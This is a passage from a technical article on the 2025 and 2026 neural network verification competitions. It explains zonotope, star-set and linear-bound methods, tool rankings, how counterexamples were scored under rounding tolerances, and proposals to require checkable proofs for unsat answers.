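where e2 and e3 cover the error of replacing each ReLU with a straight line. Subtracting twice the second from the first gives

h(x) = 0.125 + 0.25·e2 − 0.375·e3,

which is at most 0.75. The e1 terms cancel because both neurons depend on the same x, a connection that intervals ignore. The result matches the best linear bound. This is partly luck, since the standard zonotope formula fixes the slope for the second neuron at 0.25, and here that happens to be the best choice. α,β-CROWN can adjust its slopes to the property in question.

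PyRAT, developed at CEA-List, uses several variants of zonotopes. It splits inputs on small problems and ReLU neurons on larger networks. Its team chose the machine without a graphics processor in 2025 and still came third. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits inputs and neurons at the same time and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. As Kaulen and colleagues report, it also repeatedly narrows the input set around the inputs that could still be unsafe, which has a similar aim to clipping.

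### Star sets

nnenum, from Stony Brook University, and NNV, from Vanderbilt University, use star sets. A star set resembles a zonotope, but its unknowns must satisfy a list of linear constraints instead of each simply lying between −1 and 1. This makes it possible to process a ReLU exactly. If the sign of a neuron is uncertain, the verifier cuts the set in two, adds one constraint to each half and continues with both.

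On the small network, the first ReLU splits the inputs at x = 0 and the second splits them at x = 0.5. This leaves three star sets, on which h equals 0, x and 1 − x respectively. These are the same three cases as in the proof by hand, and the largest output is exactly 0.5.

The exact method can be slow because the number of sets can double with every uncertain neuron, and finding the largest output on a set means solving a linear program. NNV and nnenum therefore try faster approximations before using it. NNV begins with a fixed number of simulations to look for counterexamples, then tries increasingly precise approximations, and uses the exact method last. When a property fails, the exact method can also compute the complete set of counterexamples, which is useful for repairing the network. nnenum also combines several levels of approximation, including zonotopes and bounds like those of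 CROWN. It is designed for ReLU networks and runs on ordinary processors.

### What an unsat answer guarantees

A sat answer rests on a counterexample whichever tool gives it, but the tools' unsat answers differ in what they guarantee.

When α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA or nnenum returns unsat, it has covered every allowed input with bounds or exact sets. If the method and code are correct, no counterexample exists in exact arithmetic. Rounding could still make the result wrong, though PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for it. Their 2026 description limits this claim to CPUs, and that year they entered PyRAT on a machine with a GPU.

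Even then, the proof covers a mathematical model of the network, not the program that runs it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) criticizes existing neural network verifiers for this and proposes checking the code itself. It provides 912 test problems written in C and uses them to evaluate eight general software verifiers.

NNV gives the same kind of proof when it uses star sets, but it also has a mode that uses conformal prediction, a statistical method. This mode runs the network on a sample of inputs and estimates a region that will contain the output for a new random input with a chosen probability. It handles large networks better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. In the small network with the limit at 0.45, 95% of the allowed inputs satisfy the property, so the claim that a random input satisfies it with 95% probability would be true even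 though the property fails. The contest scores unsat answers from both modes the same way.

SobolBox, written by Sarthak Das of IIT Gandhinagar, treats the network as a black box and tests inputs from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling. It then searches near the most extreme results for higher and lower outputs. If all the outputs it finds stay within the limit, it may answer unsat without a proof. The true range of outputs is at least as wide as the range found, and the search may miss a narrow peak between the tested points. Das describes these unsat answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

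### Are the methods converging?

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools seemed to be converging on combining linear bound propagation with branch and bound and running both on GPUs. The top two tools worked this way, but third-placed PyRAT used zonotopes and no GPU.

The organisers repeated the remark after the 2026 contest, where the evidence was stronger. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor, compared with four of seven the year before. PyRAT had switched too. Ladner and colleagues list these tools at the top of the regular track:

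| Place in 2026 | Tool | Score | Main way of bounding outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | Linear bounds |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2,278.6 | Linear bounds, zonotopes and star sets |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | Zonotopes |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | Linear bounds |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | Star sets |

The top four tools all use branch and bound or a closely related method. Their ways of computing bounds differ more, though zonotopes and linear bounds are similar enough to give the same result on the small network. NNV uses its graphics processor only for the probabilistic mode. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth, but this is weak evidence about its method because the two contest reports list the same version of its code.

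The newcomer, vibecheck, came within 3% of the winner's score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the tool in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that a language model writes from a person's instructions. Bak described the work in a July 2026 blog post, "Verifying neural networks with vibe coding".

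vibecheck combines most of the techniques in this section: tuned slopes, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its authors say that only the last of these may contain something new. Wehbe and Bak also belong to the team behind nnenum, which runs on ordinary processors and came 11th with 489.3 points. The comparison fits the organisers' remark, but it is not a clean test of the methods, because nnenum also attempted far fewer benchmarks and lost points for wrong answers.

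The result suggests that a small team with an AI programming agent can now rebuild and combine published verification methods quickly. It is weaker evidence that the code is sound. No other entrant refuted any of vibecheck's 1,947 unsat answers in the regular track, but nobody has independently checked the proofs for most of them.

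## The results, and how the counterexamples were checked

α,β-CROWN won the regular track in 2025, and NeuralSAT and PyRAT came second and third. Kaulen and colleagues calculated every score twice, with two different tests for counterexamples. Under zero tolerance, a counterexample has to break the property exactly when the organisers replay it. Under small tolerance, it may miss by up to 0.000001.

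| Place | Tool | Score, zero tolerance | Wrong answers, zero tolerance | Score, small tolerance | Wrong answers, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 0 | 1,600.0 | 0 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 5 | 1,360.1 | 17 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 0 | 1,218.5 | 2 |
| 4 | CORA | 987.2 | 2 | 954.6 | 20 |
| 5 | NNV | 796.4 | 0 | 697.3 | 19 |
| 6 | nnenum | 740.3 | 0 | 740.8 | 0 |
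| 7 | SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 | 529.0 | 437 |

The official places follow the zero-tolerance scores. As Wu told participants, the other count only swaps fifth and sixth place.

Under small tolerance, α,β-CROWN scored 1,600, the maximum for 16 benchmarks worth 100 points each, so no tool beat it on any benchmark. Under zero tolerance, NNV beat it on CIFAR-100 and PyRAT beat it on MetaRoom. Only α,β-CROWN and nnenum gave no wrong answers under either tolerance.

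A tool loses points for a wrong answer, which can be either a false proof or a sat answer without a valid counterexample. SobolBox probably made the second mistake on SAT ReLU, where it gave 33 wrong answers. It earned no points for unsat answers there, although 50 of the 100 formulas are unsatisfiable. If it had answered unsat whenever its search failed, it would probably have been right on some of those 50.

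In the extended track, α,β-CROWN came first or tied for first on eight of the nine benchmarks. It was the only tool with results on LSNC-ReLU and Traffic Signs, and it tied with PyRAT on CCTSDB and Collins Aerospace. Its benchmark scores total 885.9, and those of PyRAT, the next best, total 507.4. NNV led on Yolo with 71 unsat answers on 72 instances, ten more than α,β-CROWN. No tool found a counterexample on Yolo, so there was none to refute these answers. The extended track had no wrong answers in either count, so its scores are the same in both.

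### Why there are two counts

Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, each step rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A large network adds thousands of numbers, and different hardware and software may add them in different orders, so the same input can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

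This matters only when an output is very close to the limit. In 2025, however, the organisers noticed for the first time that some counterexamples broke the property on the machine that found them but not on the machine that replayed them.

The example network h shows why neither test is always right. Its largest output is 0.5, at x = 0.5. Suppose a specification requires an input with h(x) ≥ 0.5000005. No such input exists, so the right answer is unsat. But the output at x = 0.5 is only 0.0000005 too low, so x = 0.5 is accepted as a counterexample under a small tolerance. A verifier that correctly answers unsat then loses 150 points.

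Now suppose that the specification defines a counterexample as an input x with h(x) ≥ 0.5. The right answer is sat, and x = 0.5 is the only counterexample. A larger network that computes the same function might return 0.49999997 at that input because of rounding. The exact test would then reject the only counterexample, and a false unsat answer would not be penalized.

### What changed between the counts

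Small tolerance raises the number of wrong answers from 62 to 495. All 433 additional ones are unsat answers, and they come from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tool | Additional wrong answers | Score, zero tolerance | Score, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoundnessBench | NeuralSAT | 12 | 84.0 | 0 |
| SoundnessBench | CORA | 18 | 36.0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | NNV | 19 | 100.0 | 0 |
| safeNLP | SobolBox | 382 | 64.4 | 0 |
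| MetaRoom | PyRAT | 2 | 100.0 | 68.7 |

Each tool has the same number of point-earning sat answers in both counts. This is surprising because the contest rules penalise a tool for an invalid counterexample when another tool answers unsat, so a stricter test should have lowered some tools' scores for sat answers.

On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN earned points on all 1,080 instances, with 433 unsat and 647 sat answers. Under zero tolerance, SobolBox earned points for 795 unsat answers on the same instances. At least 362 of these must contradict sat answers from α,β-CROWN, so the organisers gave points for opposite answers on the same instances. A near miss probably earned points for the tool that found it but could not refute another tool's unsat answer. Kaulen and colleagues do not describe such a rule, so this is an inference from their tables.

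Some near misses seem to have earned points even though they missed by more than 0.000001. On Dist Shift, four tools each earned points for seven sat answers under small tolerance, but the table of individual results lists only three instances as sat. This did not affect the ranking, because no tool lost points on that benchmark.

In 2021, the organisers settled contradictions between tools by majority vote. The notes in VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results* list two alternatives, blaming a tool that disagrees with all the others or ignoring the conflict. For near misses, the zero-tolerance count of 2025 seems to have the same effect as ignoring the conflict.

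### SoundnessBench and MetaRoom

All 50 SoundnessBench instances have a planted counterexample, so every unsat answer is wrong. α,β-CROWN returned sat on all 50. NeuralSAT returned sat on 30 and unsat on 12, and CORA returned unsat on 18. NeuralSAT gained 120 points and CORA gained 180 for these wrong answers under zero tolerance, but under small tolerance NeuralSAT lost 1,800 points and CORA lost 2,700.

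A small tolerance clearly gives the better result here, and it also shows how close to the limit the counterexamples were. No exact counterexample contradicted any of CORA's 18 false answers, so at least 18 of the 50 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN submitted must have failed the exact test. The benchmark's design may explain this, since the planted wrong answers win by only a small margin.

Nobody knows the right answers to the MetaRoom instances in advance. PyRAT answered unsat on 97 of the 100 and sat on the other three, which put it first under zero tolerance. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each found counterexamples on five instances. Under small tolerance, two of PyRAT's unsat answers count as wrong, which lowers its benchmark score by 31 points.

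Those two answers may still be correct. PyRAT ran on ordinary processors in 2025, and its developers say it accounts for rounding there. The published results don't show whether the supposed counterexamples exist only because of the tolerance, like x = 0.5 for h(x) ≥ 0.5000005, or are real and failed the exact test because of rounding, in which case PyRAT's proofs are wrong.

### CIFAR-100 and safeNLP

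NNV answered unsat on 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and won the benchmark under zero tolerance. α,β-CROWN found 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples, for a score of 67.9. Under small tolerance, 19 of NNV's answers were wrong. The other 171 earned 1,710 points, but penalties for the 19 wrong ones totaled 2,850, so NNV's score fell from 100 to 0.

This also helped NNV's rivals, because the organisers measure every score against the best tool's. Once α,β-CROWN had the highest total, PyRAT's score rose from 45.3 to 66.7, although its answers did not change. NNV's fifth place in the official ranking depends on this benchmark, since its lead over nnenum is only 56 points.

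NNV probably used its probabilistic mode here, which does not give a full proof. Almost all its runs took between 75 and 80 seconds, whereas PyRAT's took from about 9 to 105 seconds, as one would expect if some proofs need more splitting than others. NNV also settled only one of the 200 TinyImageNet instances, although that benchmark's network has the same number of layers as one of the CIFAR-100 networks. If NNV had found 190 full proofs with star sets, it should have settled more TinyImageNet instances. Kaulen and colleagues do not say which mode it used, so this is a guess.

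SobolBox's wrong answers on safeNLP rose from 21 to 403. False unsat answers are expected from a tool that only samples inputs. It is less clear why so many of the other tools' counterexamples were borderline. One possible reason is that attacks often push an input to the edge of the allowed range, where rounding can put it just outside.

SobolBox ended with −54,170 points on safeNLP, but a benchmark score cannot fall below 0. The 382 additional wrong answers therefore lowered its final result by only 64 points, less than NNV lost for 19 such answers.

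### The 2026 rule

The organisers changed the test for the 2026 contest. Ladner and colleagues object to a general tolerance because loosening an instance's limits can change it from unsat to sat. The new rule therefore requires a submitted input to lie exactly within the allowed range. The organisers then run the network on that input on a CPU, using fixed versions of ONNX Runtime and related software, and check the output.

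| Result of the replay | Points for the sat answer | Effect on rivals' unsat answers |
|---|---|---|
| The output breaks the property exactly | 10 | They count as wrong |
| The output misses by at most 0.0001 | 10 | None |
| The output misses by more, or the input lies outside the range | −150 | None |

If the specification is h(x) ≥ 0.5000005, a tool that submits x = 0.5 gets 10 points for a near miss. A verifier that answers unsat also keeps its 10 points, but would have lost 150 under the small tolerance of 2025.

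The rule protects correct proofs from near misses, but it still gives full points to both answers when they contradict each other. It resembles what the organisers seem to have done under zero tolerance in 2025, and it has the same weakness. A false unsat answer keeps its points if all the known counterexamples for the instance are near misses. The 30 false unsat answers on SoundnessBench would probably have earned points under the new rule too.

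David Shriver, who entered a new tool called Agate in 2026, blames its last place partly on a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

The organisers concede that the new rule cannot settle every borderline case. The replay involves rounding, so its output may differ from the exact mathematical value that many verifiers analyse. When a counterexample is extremely close to the limit, the verdict can still depend on how the network is run. Using the same software for every replay makes the verdict repeatable, but another implementation could give a different one.

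*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* proposes verifying the program itself, so that the proof would also cover rounding. But the networks in its test problems have at most 170,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-100 networks have at least 2.5 million. The approach would have to scale much further to replace the contest's current method.

### Requiring proofs for unsat answers

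Under both the 2025 tests and the 2026 rule, a false unsat answer still earns points if nobody finds a counterexample.

Some wrong unsat answers probably earned points on CIFAR-100. The benchmark's proposers write that around 18% of its 200 instances, or about 36, have counterexamples, so at most about 164 unsat answers can be right. NNV earned points for 171 even under small tolerance, so about seven of those were probably wrong, although no other tool refuted them. The 18% is approximate, so the number of wrong answers could be somewhat higher or lower.

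As a remedy, Kaulen and colleagues set the long-term goal of requiring a proof with every unsat answer. A separate program, the checker, would then confirm the proof without relying on the verifier. The research they cite includes *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025) by Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer. Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT.

Tools that use branch and bound already compute most of what such a proof needs: a list of cases and a bound for each. For the example network and the property h(x) ≤ 0.6, the proof could consist of two cases:

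- If x ≤ 0, both ReLU terms are zero, so h(x) = 0.
- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x, and ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ 0.5(x − 0.5), so h(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every x between −1 and 1, that each inequality is valid, and that both bounds are below 0.6. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose the split or the slope of 0.5.

If a bug led the verifier to use a slope of 2 in the second case, the checker would reject the proof, because the line would not stay below the ReLU. At x = 1, the line is at 1 but the ReLU is at 0.5. The checker would also reject a proof that left out one of the cases. In a deep network, the bounds on the hidden neurons need the same kind of justification, layer by layer.

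Checking a proof is easier than searching for one, because the checker does not have to try different splits or tune slopes. The main difficulty is the number of cases, which ran into the millions in the tests of clipping. A full proof would have to record every case the verifier closed and the numbers that justify the bound for each one. Techniques such as clipping and cutting planes reduce the number of cases, but the checker must then confirm those steps too. Each step also takes longer if the checker uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

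Requiring proofs for unsat answers would change the ranking of tools that cannot supply them. SobolBox would lose all the points from its unsat answers (1,122 under zero tolerance) and keep only those from its 317 sat answers. NNV would have to rely on star sets instead of its probabilistic mode.

However, proofs would not end the disputes over rounding. If a program computing h returned 0.50000006 at some other input, that input would seem to be a second counterexample for h(x) ≥ 0.5, although a checker could correctly confirm that none exists in exact arithmetic. The organisers would still have to decide whether the contest is about the mathematical function or the program that computes it.
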